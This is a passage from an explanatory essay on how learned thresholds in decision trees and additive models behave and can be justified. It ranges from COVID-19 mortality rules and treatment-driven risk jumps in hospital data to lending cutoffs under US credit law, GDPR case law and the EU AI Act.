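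Intensive care poses a different problem because almost every patient there has abnormal blood results. At least three-quarters of the French survivors had a CRP of 78 or more, nearly double the rule's threshold, and at least three-quarters had lymphocytes of 14% or less. The second and third tests would therefore have predicted death for most of them even if the first had not.

Better thresholds for CRP and lymphocytes might not have helped with the French patients. Median CRP was 146 among those who died and 136 among survivors, and the median for lymphocytes was 9% in both groups. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. Both seem to lose most of their value once doctors have already selected the sickest patients, so the problem was the inputs as well as the thresholds. In the Dutch group, all three inputs still differed clearly between survivors and those who died, so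 the failure there probably had more to do with the thresholds.

Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, tested the inputs without the Wuhan thresholds. They fitted a new model to LDH, CRP, lymphocytes, age and sex in 30 Italian patients. Its AUC was 0.91 in that group and between 0.80 and 0.88 in a second group, depending on when the blood was taken. In a third group, of older and critically ill patients, it fell to 0.60 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). Only 62 people in that group had all the necessary tests, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the French results. The same researchers also followed 20 critically ill patients and saw LDH, CRP and lymphocytes fluctuate widely from day to day, so a patient near a threshold could get a different prediction the next day.

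A more basic obstacle was that only 120 of the 841 patients in Makhija and colleagues' records had taken all the tests the rule needed. In a follow-up paper, *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (2022), Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues suggest that such models may be specific to a population. They built new ones for Indian patients, but had to leave out LDH because too few hospital records included it.

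### Thresholds in later models

If an LDH of 365 marked a real boundary in the disease, other studies should have found a similar number after adjusting for the type of test. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which an LDH above 445 counted as a significant risk factor for death in severe cases. That threshold is 22% higher, but those patients were already severely ill, so the difference may reflect the different groups.

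Thresholds for procalcitonin, a blood marker that doctors use to detect bacterial infection, vary more widely. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* (El-Solh, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) tested four other models from China on 1,634 American veterans. Three of the models divided patients by procalcitonin, at 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05 nanograms per millilitre, a tenfold difference. All four did worse on the veterans, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.72 compared with 0.77 to 0.92 in the original studies. Readable COVID-19 models with learned thresholds often did worse on patients from elsewhere, so the Wuhan tree was not unusual.

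Lantieri and colleagues looked more closely at how a threshold varies. They grew 1,000 trees of at most two levels, each on a random 70% of 143 patients, 99 with severe COVID-19 and 44 with mild illness. Every tree split first on CRP, but the threshold differed. Most of the thresholds were close to 1.7 mg per decilitre, and a smaller cluster was near 4.0. Trees that split first at the lower value often split again near 4.0 on the next level.

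The researchers found nothing else about the patients that could explain the two clusters, and concluded that the clusters were a product of training. This could have happened because relatively few patients had intermediate CRP values. Three-quarters of the mild patients had a CRP of 1.33 or less, and three-quarters of the severe patients had 5.5 or more. Thresholds anywhere between those values would have had similar scores, so a handful of patients could have determined which one was selected.

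Lantieri and colleagues nevertheless report a single threshold, the average, which was 2.16. Hardly any of the trees can have used that number, since it lies between the clusters. When they increased the repetitions to 5,000, the average was 2.18, with an interval from 2.13 to 2.24. This narrow interval describes how precisely 5,000 repetitions estimate their own average, and more repetitions would narrow it further without adding any patients.

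They then compare their result with the Wuhan CRP threshold, 4.12 in their units, and call the two consistent, especially because of the cluster near 4.0. They suggest that doctors might eventually combine the numbers. A CRP below 2.18 would mean mild illness, a value from 2.18 up to 4.12 would mean severe illness without extra risk of death, and anything higher would mean severe illness with a 50% chance of dying. But the Wuhan tree applied 4.12 only to patients whose LDH was below 365, and it could still predict survival for a patient above 4.12 who passed the lymphocyte test. The thousand trees support using CRP to tell these severe patients from these mild ones, but they don't support a boundary at 2.18. They also can't support any claim about the risk of death, because they didn't predict death.

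## What thresholds reveal about causes and human practice

Risk sometimes changes abruptly at a particular number, and human decisions can be the cause. If doctors start a treatment once a blood test reaches a round number, patients just above it may survive more often than patients just below it, even though the disease gets steadily worse as the test result rises. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched hospital records for patterns like this.

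### Models that can show a jump

They used additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

risk score = baseline + curve for age + curve for blood pressure + …

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, and a standard formula turns it into a probability. The program builds each input's curve from many small decision trees that test only that input. Each tree adds a step or two, and hundreds of them together make steps fine enough to follow almost any shape. The resulting curve shows whether risk jumps or climbs gradually, which a single threshold can't show, much as a smooth curve did for the Everglades data.

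To test for a jump at a threshold, Lengerich and colleagues replace the step with a straight slope between the levels on either side and measure how much less accurately the slope predicts who died. To find reversals, they look for places where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. They ignore valleys, because many blood tests have a healthy range in the middle with more risk on both sides. A peak in the middle is stranger, since it means the most abnormal patients do better than moderately abnormal ones.

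They also refit each model on 100 random resamples to see which details persist. The test for jumps is probably biased slightly towards finding them, because the program fitted the steps to the data but never refitted the slope.

### How a treatment rule makes a jump

Suppose that without treatment, the risk of death rises by one percentage point for every 10 units of some blood marker, from zero at 0 to 40% at 400. The treatment has its own dangers, and treated patients have a 12% risk whatever their marker level. Everyone above 120 would therefore be safer with it. But the hospital's guideline is to treat patients above 200, which is easier to remember, and the doctors follow it strictly.

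The hospital's records will show risk climbing to 20% just below 200 and then dropping to 12%. The drop occurs because the doctors' decision changes abruptly at 200, though the disease and the effect of the treatment do not. Patients between 120 and 200 run a higher risk than they need to. For example, treatment would have cut the risk for someone at 190 from 19% to 12%.

If doctors follow the guideline loosely, the jump becomes a hump. For example, if the share of patients treated rises evenly from none at 150 to all at 250, the observed risk peaks at about 16% near 185 and then falls smoothly to 12%. Lengerich and colleagues simulated four kinds of treatment benefit, each with strict and loose adherence to the guideline, and every oddity in the resulting curves was a jump or a reversal.

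A stump would miss the drop in risk at 200. With strict doctors and patients' markers spread evenly from 0 to 400, the best single threshold lies between 85 and 86, where nothing happens, because the low risk of patients with very low markers outweighs the drop.

### Urea, blood pressure, creatinine and sodium

Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to pneumonia patients treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and to three collections of intensive care records from one hospital, spanning about three decades. Each curve shows the risk linked to one measurement after the model has adjusted for the others. Urea nitrogen and creatinine are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

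| Measurement | Pattern in the risk of death | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen | Rose quickly from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 80 | Pneumonia |
| Systolic blood pressure | Jumped up as pressure fell below 80 mmHg | Pneumonia |
| Creatinine | Highest from 3 to 5 mg/dL, lower beyond that | Intensive care, newest records |
| Sodium | Rose above 145 mEq/L, then fell from 150 | Intensive care, all three collections |

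The sodium result is the most convincing. Too much sodium in the blood is dangerous, yet patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145. The newest records, which include treatments, show that doctors gave more water and dilute fluids once sodium reached about 150, the level where the risk began to fall.

The creatinine pattern is less clear. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6, and Lengerich and colleagues suggest that more patients with moderate levels might benefit from it. The rise at 6 fits their explanation well, but risk was highest between 3 and 5, even though dialysis use had already risen at 3. Another possibility is that many patients with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years and live on regular dialysis, while a moderate level is more often a sign of sudden damage from the illness that brought the patient in.

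For urea, the best evidence comes from comparing the three collections. In the oldest, risk rose steeply between 20 and 35 mg/dL and then levelled off. In the newer ones, most of that rise had gone. Kidneys haven't changed in thirty years, so better care is a plausible reason, although the hospital's mix of patients may have changed too. Risk also used to jump at ages 50, 55 and 60. Those jumps have since smoothed out, but one at 80 remains. The body doesn't change abruptly at round-numbered ages, so the jumps may well come from how doctors treat patients at those ages.

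The blood pressure result is the hardest to attribute to doctors. Lengerich and colleagues read the jump in risk at 80 as a sign that doctors used that value as a treatment cut-off. But if a helpful treatment began below 80, risk should drop there, and it rose. In their simulations, a rise at the start of treatment means that treatment came too early and did harm. The pneumonia data don't record treatments, so this can't be checked, and the jump might be biological, since very low blood pressure can deprive organs of blood.

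The researchers accept that only prospective studies could establish the causes, and that some jumps may come from ranges with few patients.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of this kind is older and involves no numerical threshold. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

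The team also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, though doctors knew that asthma itself couldn't protect patients. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

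The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. The team could have fixed that, but decided against using the networks because nobody could tell what other such patterns they had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, as a negative weight that anyone could see and change.

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate. The asthma effect appeared again, and so did two similar effects that the original project had not noticed, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. In the later analysis by Lengerich and colleagues, chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%.

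Finding the problem required a model that people could read. However, the model contained nothing about intensive care, so the explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues only suspected that the same cause applied to lung disease and chest pain.

They were equally careful about two small jumps in the curve for age, at 67 and 86. Retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first, and doctors might treat people over 85 differently. But they also list overfitting, correlation with other inputs and unmeasured causes as possible explanations, and say that they can't yet tell from the graphs which is right. Experts are likely to question only the patterns that surprise them. If good care had made cancer look somewhat less dangerous than it is, but still dangerous, probably nobody would have noticed.

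Some features of the curves came from how staff kept records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff treated those rates as normal and entered them as 0, as they also did when nobody took a measurement. 91% of patients had a 0. A tree that split this input at 20 would mostly separate patients with normal or missing readings from patients whose reading staff had thought worth recording.

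Fixing the asthma effect is harder than finding it. An analyst can delete the asthma curve or redraw it by hand, but the data don't show how high it should be. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing treatment as an input, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. That might help a researcher understand the data, but it is less useful for deciding on admission, because the treatment comes afterwards. The hospital needs to know what would happen to people with asthma if it sent them home, but it has hardly ever done so.

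### Inputs that only correct other inputs

A model can also need an input that has no relation to the outcome at all. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such inputs suppressor variables. In their simplest example, the first input equals the outcome minus the second input, and the second input is unrelated to the outcome:

x₁ = y − x₂, so y = x₁ + x₂

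The best linear model adds the two inputs with equal weight and predicts y perfectly. On its own, x₂ provides no information about y, so anyone who took the weights as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that it is as informative as x₁.

Haufe and colleagues also describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. A decision tree can need age for the same reason. Suppose healthy younger people have a reading of 120, the disease adds 20 points, being over 60 also adds 20, and half of each age group is ill. Ill younger people and healthy older people then both have a reading of 140, and ill older people have 160.

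A tree can diagnose everyone correctly if it predicts health at 130 or below, predicts illness above 150, and splits on age in between, predicting illness for younger patients and health for older ones. If the four groups are equally large, a tree without age misdiagnoses a quarter of the patients. But the path for a healthy older patient ends with "over 60, therefore healthy", and a reader could easily conclude that ageing protects people from the disease.

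Comparing the age groups directly would expose the mistake, because half of each group is ill. Removing age to see whether accuracy falls would not expose it, because accuracy does fall.

Whether age is "important" here depends on the question. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that an input should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the outcome. That definition suits a researcher looking for the causes of the disease, but not someone who wants to know which inputs the tree uses. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that a suppressor such as age becomes related to the outcome once the other input is fixed. Among people with a reading of 140, knowing someone's age is enough to tell whether they are ill. Age is therefore relevant within that group on Salmon's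 theory of explanation, even though it has nothing to do with why anyone has the disease.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that additive models have the same problem. In intensive care records from the same source that Lengerich's team used, the paper found that the model used one input that carried no information about mortality, and another whose effect in the model was the opposite of its own relation with mortality. A curve might therefore also be reversed because it corrects some other measurement.

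Their remedy is to check whether each input's curve rises and falls with the model's final prediction. In the blood pressure example, age is unrelated to the final prediction, so it scores zero. The check wouldn't have caught the asthma rule, however, because patients with asthma did die less often.

### Thresholds as hypotheses

One response to these possibilities is to treat a learned threshold as a guess that needs testing, as Saveliev and colleagues do with DNA and RNA. They check that an input is selected repeatedly, that it is related to the outcome on its own, and that the model gets worse without it. Age in the blood pressure example would fail the second check, so suppressors should rarely pass. The drawback is that inputs that matter only in combination would fail it too.

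The researchers tested one of their findings in the laboratory. RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, pauses at certain points. They had trained models to distinguish about 250,000 pause sites from the same number of other sites, and one tree used the number of times the letter G occurred in the ten positions before the site. They then inserted, near the start of a human gene, a stretch of 377 letters without any G, and pausing along that stretch almost disappeared. When they turned the insert around, which put Gs back into the copied RNA, the pauses returned.

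The experiment is good evidence that the Gs help cause the pauses, which no tree could have shown. But it compared no Gs with a large number, so it doesn't test a threshold. Finding out whether anything special happens at, say, three Gs in ten would require inserts with two, three and four.

Another of their trees would suit such a test. The protein PTBP1 makes cells skip some pieces of RNA and keep others. The tree splits the pieces by whether the letter pair CU occurs at least five more times before the piece than after it. When it did, PTBP1 caused skipping in 79% of the pieces, compared with 48% overall. Saveliev and colleagues suggest using the rule to design sequences, and testing designs with a surplus of three, four, five and six would show whether the effect jumps or grows gradually.

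### Agreement with guidelines

In medicine, researchers can compare a learned threshold with one that doctors already use. Deng, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators*, did this for 13 measurements. Their program searches for short formulas that can include switches of the form

1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

where b is the threshold and a sets how sharply the switch turns on. With a large a it is almost a step, and with a small one it is a gentle slope. This is an improvement on a tree, which makes every threshold look equally sharp.

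Four of the 13 thresholds fell within 10% of the guideline value and seven within 20%. The table shows six of them.

| Measurement | Learned threshold | Guideline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | 99 mg/dL | 100 | 1% |
| Waist | 92.7 cm | 88 | 5% |
| Mean arterial pressure | 69.9 mmHg | 65 | 8% |
| Oxygen saturation | 76% | 92% | 17% |
| Lactate | 4.72 mmol/L | 2.0 | 136% |
| Triglycerides | 29.9 mg/dL | 150 | 80% |

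Percentages are a poor way to judge agreement. The oxygen threshold counts as fairly close by that measure, but a patient at 76% is in an emergency, while a patient at 92% may only need monitoring. The triglyceride threshold puts almost everyone in the high-risk group, and Deng and colleagues rightly call it a failure that a reviewer should reject. The failure was at least easy to spot, because the number appears in the formula in ordinary units.

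A more serious problem is that the models were predicting risk scores the researchers had calculated from the same measurements, not death or disease. An additive model identified the high scores almost perfectly, with AUCs from 0.996 to 1.000. For the two intensive care data sets, Deng and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the scores and the measurements. If a score gives a point for glucose of 100 or more, a learned threshold of 99 has recovered the scoring rule, and we learn nothing new about glucose. The researchers describe agreement as a check on plausibility, do not claim that a threshold is causally correct, and advise readers to treat learned thresholds as "hypotheses to be scrutinized".

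Predicting actual deaths would remove the circularity but not the ambiguity. In the blood marker example, the jump lies exactly at the guideline's threshold of 200, although treatment should start at 120. The jump matches the guideline only because doctors followed it, and the match would have been just as good if the guideline's threshold had been 250. A researcher who didn't know this might take the match as evidence that 200 is the right threshold.

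Disagreement is hard to interpret as well. A learned threshold can differ from a sound guideline because the patients are sicker, because the outcome is different, or because other inputs in the formula already account for most of the prediction. For example, when lactate alone was used to pick out high-risk patients, the guideline value of 2.0 classified 79% of patients correctly, averaged over the high-risk and low-risk groups, while the learned value of 4.7 classified only 58% correctly.

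### Telling biology from practice

An analyst should first check the jump against a smooth curve, much as Giannoni and colleagues recommend. A jump that passes this check could still come from either patients' physiology or hospital practice.

Data from elsewhere can help to show whether the body or doctors' practice causes a jump. A jump that doctors cause should move when their rules change, whereas a physical threshold, such as the freezing point of water, is the same in every country. For example, American laboratories report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and a common cut-off in intensive care scores is 3.5. Many other countries use micromoles per litre, in which 3.5 becomes about 309. A jump caused by a change in the body should occur at that same level everywhere, but one caused by doctors' habits might well appear at a round number such as 300 in hospitals that use micromoles.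 The analyst would need large samples to detect such a small shift, and would have to rule out differences between laboratory tests like those that affected the Wuhan rule for COVID-19.

Treatment records provide more direct evidence. If the use of a treatment jumps at the same value as the risk, as it did for sodium, clinical practice becomes the more likely explanation. Similar treatment on both sides of the threshold makes that explanation less likely, though the records may omit some care, such as how often a nurse checked on the patient.

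A jump caused by a strict rule can reveal what the treatment does. In the blood marker example, patients at 199 and 201 are nearly the same, but only those at 201 get treated. The drop from 20% to 12% is therefore a fair estimate of the benefit at 200. Economists and epidemiologists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody alters readings to move patients across it. It can't show what the treatment would do for a patient at 150.

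That requires an experiment. To test whether more patients with moderate creatinine might benefit from dialysis, doctors can start it earlier in some patients, chosen at random. STARRT-AKI, a trial published in 2020, did something close to this with about 3,000 critically ill patients who had sudden kidney damage. About 44% died within 90 days, whether doctors started dialysis early or waited for a clear need. The trial wasn't limited to patients with a creatinine between 3 and 5, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for that group, but its result makes long-standing kidney failure look like a better explanation for the reversed curve.

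## Whether a threshold justifies a decision about a person

Suppose an experiment showed that the risk of default jumps at an income of 34.5 thousand. The lender would still have to give an applicant who earns 33 thousand a reason for the refusal, because a fact about risk doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The lender has to justify having a cutoff, setting it at 34.5 thousand, and applying it to this person, and justifying one of these may not justify the others.

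### Voting ages and speed limits

Most countries let people vote at 18, and Austria lets them vote at 16. People don't suddenly gain political judgement on a birthday, but a fixed age is still better than testing each person's judgement, which would be expensive and give officials a way to exclude people they dislike. Several American states used literacy tests in this way to keep Black citizens from voting.

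Speed limits are similar. The usual limit in towns is 30 miles an hour (about 48 km/h) in England and 50 km/h in France. The danger barely differs between the two speeds, but drivers and police need a number they can both check, and either would do. This defence only covers numbers within a reasonable range, so it wouldn't justify a voting age of 40, even though 40 is as clear a cutoff as 18.

The lender's threshold lacks much of what makes public thresholds such as a voting age or a speed limit acceptable, though it shares some of their justification. The lender has to say yes or no to each applicant, every threshold from 31 to just below 38 thousand fits the past loans equally well, and picking one number treats everyone alike. But legislators publish a voting age in advance and answer to voters for it, while a lender may keep its threshold secret and may change it the next time it retrains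 the tree. A 17-year-old has to wait a year, as everyone older once did, and a driver can obey a speed limit by slowing down, but someone earning 33 thousand may never earn 35. The case against judging people individually is also weaker in lending, because the lender already collects bank statements and job records and could estimate each applicant's risk at little extra cost.

The lender could gain part of the defence by announcing a minimum income of 35 thousand and keeping to it for a year. Applicants would know the requirement, and no clerk could make an exception for a friend. However, that part of the defence comes from the announcement, so a manager who picked 35 thousand without looking at any data could use it too.

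### Describing a rule and defending it

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that an accurate description of a rule leaves open whether the rule is defensible. A lender therefore can't justify a rule just by showing it to people. Selbst and Barocas separate two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can fully grasp what its rules are, and nonintuitive if nobody can understand why its rules are what they are. A readable tree isn't inscrutable, but it may still be nonintuitive.

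People tend to approve a rule if it makes sense to them. Selbst and Barocas call intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a rule and evaluating it. In the loan example, a reader may accept the threshold of 34.5 thousand because it seems natural that low earners default more, but the same intuition would support 26.5 or 45 thousand. Intuition can also lead readers to reject too much. Lenders value machine learning partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, and a reader who rejects every odd-looking rule loses that benefit.

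Selbst and Barocas recommend asking how the developers built the model. For the stump, the record would be short and rather damaging. The lender used eight loans, searched for splits only on income, and relied on a software convention to choose the threshold within the gap. The tree only predicts default, so somebody also had to decide to refuse everyone in the lower leaf. These facts don't settle whether the rule is right, but they give the applicant something to dispute, such as whether eight loans are enough.

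Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. If that is the aim, people need more than a readable tree.

### Proven accuracy as a justification

Some philosophers think this attention to reasons is misplaced. Alex London (2019), and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), defend reliabilism, the view that accuracy matters more than explainability. Grote describes their case as an argument from consistency. Doctors already accept drugs on the evidence that they work, so they should accept a model on the same terms. A reliabilist lender would need to show that the rule predicts well for new applicants, but wouldn't need to explain why the threshold is 34.5 thousand.

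This is appealing because a test on new cases can expose a bad rule even when it has a plausible explanation. The Wuhan tree for COVID-19 deaths was such a rule, with a sensible medical interpretation of LDH. Grote objects that a model's accuracy carries over to new settings less reliably than a drug's effect. Accuracy can fall sharply when a hospital labels its data differently, serves different patients or uses a different camera. Grote cites a study of models that diagnosed COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays, many of which turned out to rely on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Being able to read a model helps people catch such faults, although Grote adds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere.

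Accuracy also gives no reason to prefer 32 thousand to 37 thousand if both do equally well, and it counts all mistakes the same. The stumps at 26.5 and 34.5 thousand make the same number of errors, but under the first, someone who defaults gets a loan, while under the second, someone who would have repaid is refused. Reliabilists can answer that they require proven benefit as well as accuracy, but then somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

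### A cut-off worked out from costs

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default loses 4. If an applicant's chance of default is p, the average gain from lending is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

This is positive when p is below 0.2, so the lender should refuse anyone whose risk exceeds 20%. In general, the cut-off is the gain from a repaid loan divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a default. A critic can challenge the cut-off by disputing these amounts, for instance by arguing that a default loses only 2, which would raise the cut-off to one third.

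A tree's income threshold isn't derived this way. In the earlier straight-line example, where risk falls from 80% at 20 thousand to zero at 60 thousand, the tree splits at 40 thousand. Based on the costs, the cutoff should be 50 thousand, where risk falls to 20%. The table shows what each rule would earn from 100 applicants with incomes spread evenly from 20 to 60 thousand.

| Rule | Loans | Average risk of borrowers | Total gain |
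|---|---|---|---|
| Lend above 40 thousand | 50 | 20% | 0 |
| Lend above 50 thousand | 25 | 10% | 12.5 |

If the lender uses the tree's threshold, its losses on borrowers between 40 and 50 thousand cancel out its earnings from those above 50 thousand. If the applicants above 50 thousand drop out, the tree's threshold moves to 35 thousand, although the lender should now lend to nobody, based on its costs. If the loss from a default rises to 9, the cost-based threshold moves to 55 thousand, but the tree's threshold does not change.

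A program can learn a threshold that reflects costs if it scores candidates by money. On the eight past loans, a threshold of 34.5 thousand would have earned 4, from four repaid loans, and no candidate would have earned more. A threshold of 26.5 would have earned 1, from five repaid loans and a default. The two thresholds tie when the program counts errors, but 34.5 wins when it counts money. This answers part of the sceptical argument, because scoring best is a good reason for a threshold when the score measures what the decision is for, as earnings do for a lender and Gini impurity does not. The money score still gives no reason to prefer one number over another between 31 and 38, since every threshold in that gap would have earned the same.

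The calculation requires a reliable estimate of risk, and eight loans are too few to provide one. Three of the four borrowers in the lower group defaulted, and a standard 95% interval for the underlying risk runs from 19% to 99%. That range barely includes risks low enough to lend at. In the upper group, none of the four defaulted, and the interval runs from 0 to 60%. Neither interval corrects for the search that picked these groups.

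The costs so far are also only the lender's. An applicant who would have repaid loses something by being refused, perhaps a car needed for work. If a repaid loan is worth another 1 to the borrower and the lender counts that too, the cut-off rises to 2/6, or one third, and the income line in the straight-line example falls to about 43 thousand. Whether to count the borrower's benefit is a moral or political choice that can't be settled with loan data.

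The argument so far concerns a policy, but the applicant on 33 thousand is one person. The 75% risk in the applicant's leaf describes four past borrowers. This applicant may have savings, a permanent job and ten years of rent paid on time, none of which the stump can use. The lender can reply that exceptions cost money and invite favouritism. That reply seems fair if the extra facts would rarely change a decision, but poor if they are already on file and often would.

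### What American lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

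But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, according to the commentary, a notice may give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that it was too short. A notice to the applicant on 33 thousand could therefore give income as the reason without mentioning the 34.5 thousand threshold.

The duty is less clear for the lender's two-condition tree, which also requires two years in the job. A notice that mentions only income seems to comply for the applicant who earns 33 thousand and started the job a year ago, even though a raise alone wouldn't get them the loan.

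In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB also took the position that lenders who use complex models can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying they don't understand their own model. Lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that these are accurate. The circular lists several purposes of the notice, including discouraging discrimination, letting people correct mistakes and helping them improve their credit. A notice that gives only "income" as the reason does little to help applicants improve their credit, since it doesn't tell them how far they fell short.

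The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. For example, if a lender's model led it to refuse someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that profession affected future earnings.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes that day's withdrawals as "not necessarily final". But the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted.

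Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, and the duty to give reasons isn't among them. One change that matters for thresholds is the removal of the "effects test". Under that test, a rule that hit a protected group harder could be unlawful even if nobody intended it, unless the lender could show a business need. An income threshold can easily have such an effect, and showing a business need came closer to justifying the threshold than only sending out notices does. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them.

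Some states require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct errors. An applicant could then see, for example, that the bank had mistyped their income.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

In the leading European case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. A court in Vienna then had to determine what else the company had to disclose to her. The court's expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, the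 value she received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. In a decision tree, thresholds mark the ends of such intervals.

The Viennese court referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the judges held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of significant decisions made solely by automated means. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

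Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company that claims this must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. They also held that Austria's general rule protecting trade secrets from customers' requests was incompatible with the GDPR. Their reading of the GDPR binds courts throughout the EU.

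A lender using the stump could probably comply in two sentences, telling the applicant that it used an income of 33 thousand and would have approved any income above 34.5 thousand. Under the two-condition tree, the applicant who started work a year ago would need to hear about both conditions, because a higher income alone wouldn't have changed the result. The European standard looks more useful than the American one on this point.

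The judges linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest the decision, but an applicant who wants to contest the threshold itself may get little help. The Viennese court had asked whether the company must reveal where its parameters came from, and the ruling doesn't expressly require that. The lender would have to disclose the threshold of 34.5 thousand if that was the simplest way to explain the result, but probably not the eight loans it came from.

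### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not help if a loan officer has the final word. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can still apply. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the organisation that used the system to decide, even if another company built it. In the stump example, the lender would have to explain that software predicted default from the applicant's income, and how much weight the loan officer gave to the prediction.

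Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), but it is less certain when the right in Article 86 starts to apply to them. A 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules are sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't obviously cover it. But the postponed sections include the rules that define "high-risk". A lender could argue that the right doesn't apply to any system until those rules take effect, so an applicant refused today would be unwise to rely on it.

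Whether the Act applies may also depend on where the number came from. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the lender's software would fall outside the Act if a manager had typed in 34.5 thousand. It might fall within the Act if it had learned the same number from data, although a single comparison is a borderline case.

### What the applicant on 33 thousand would hear

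The table applies each standard to the original stump.

| Standard | What the lender would have to say |
|---|---|
| American notice | The reason was income. |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The bank used AI, which relied on a recorded income of 33 thousand, and the applicant can correct that figure. |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | The lender used only income and would have approved anyone above 34.5 thousand. |
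| Article 86, once it applies | Software predicted default from income, and the lender followed the prediction. |
| Clear public rule | The lender announced the line beforehand and applies it to everyone. |
| Selbst and Barocas | The lender chose the line by searching eight past loans, and somebody decided to refuse everyone below it. |
| Reliabilism | The rule has predicted well for new applicants like this one. |
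| Costs | The estimated risk is 75%, and lending loses money above 20%. |

The lender could meet all four legal standards on the day it built the tree, without any evidence that the rule works. It could also state the cost-based reason, though its estimate of the risk is very uncertain. The reliabilist standard would take longest to meet, because a lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some applicants below the threshold.

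## Reasons produced after the decision

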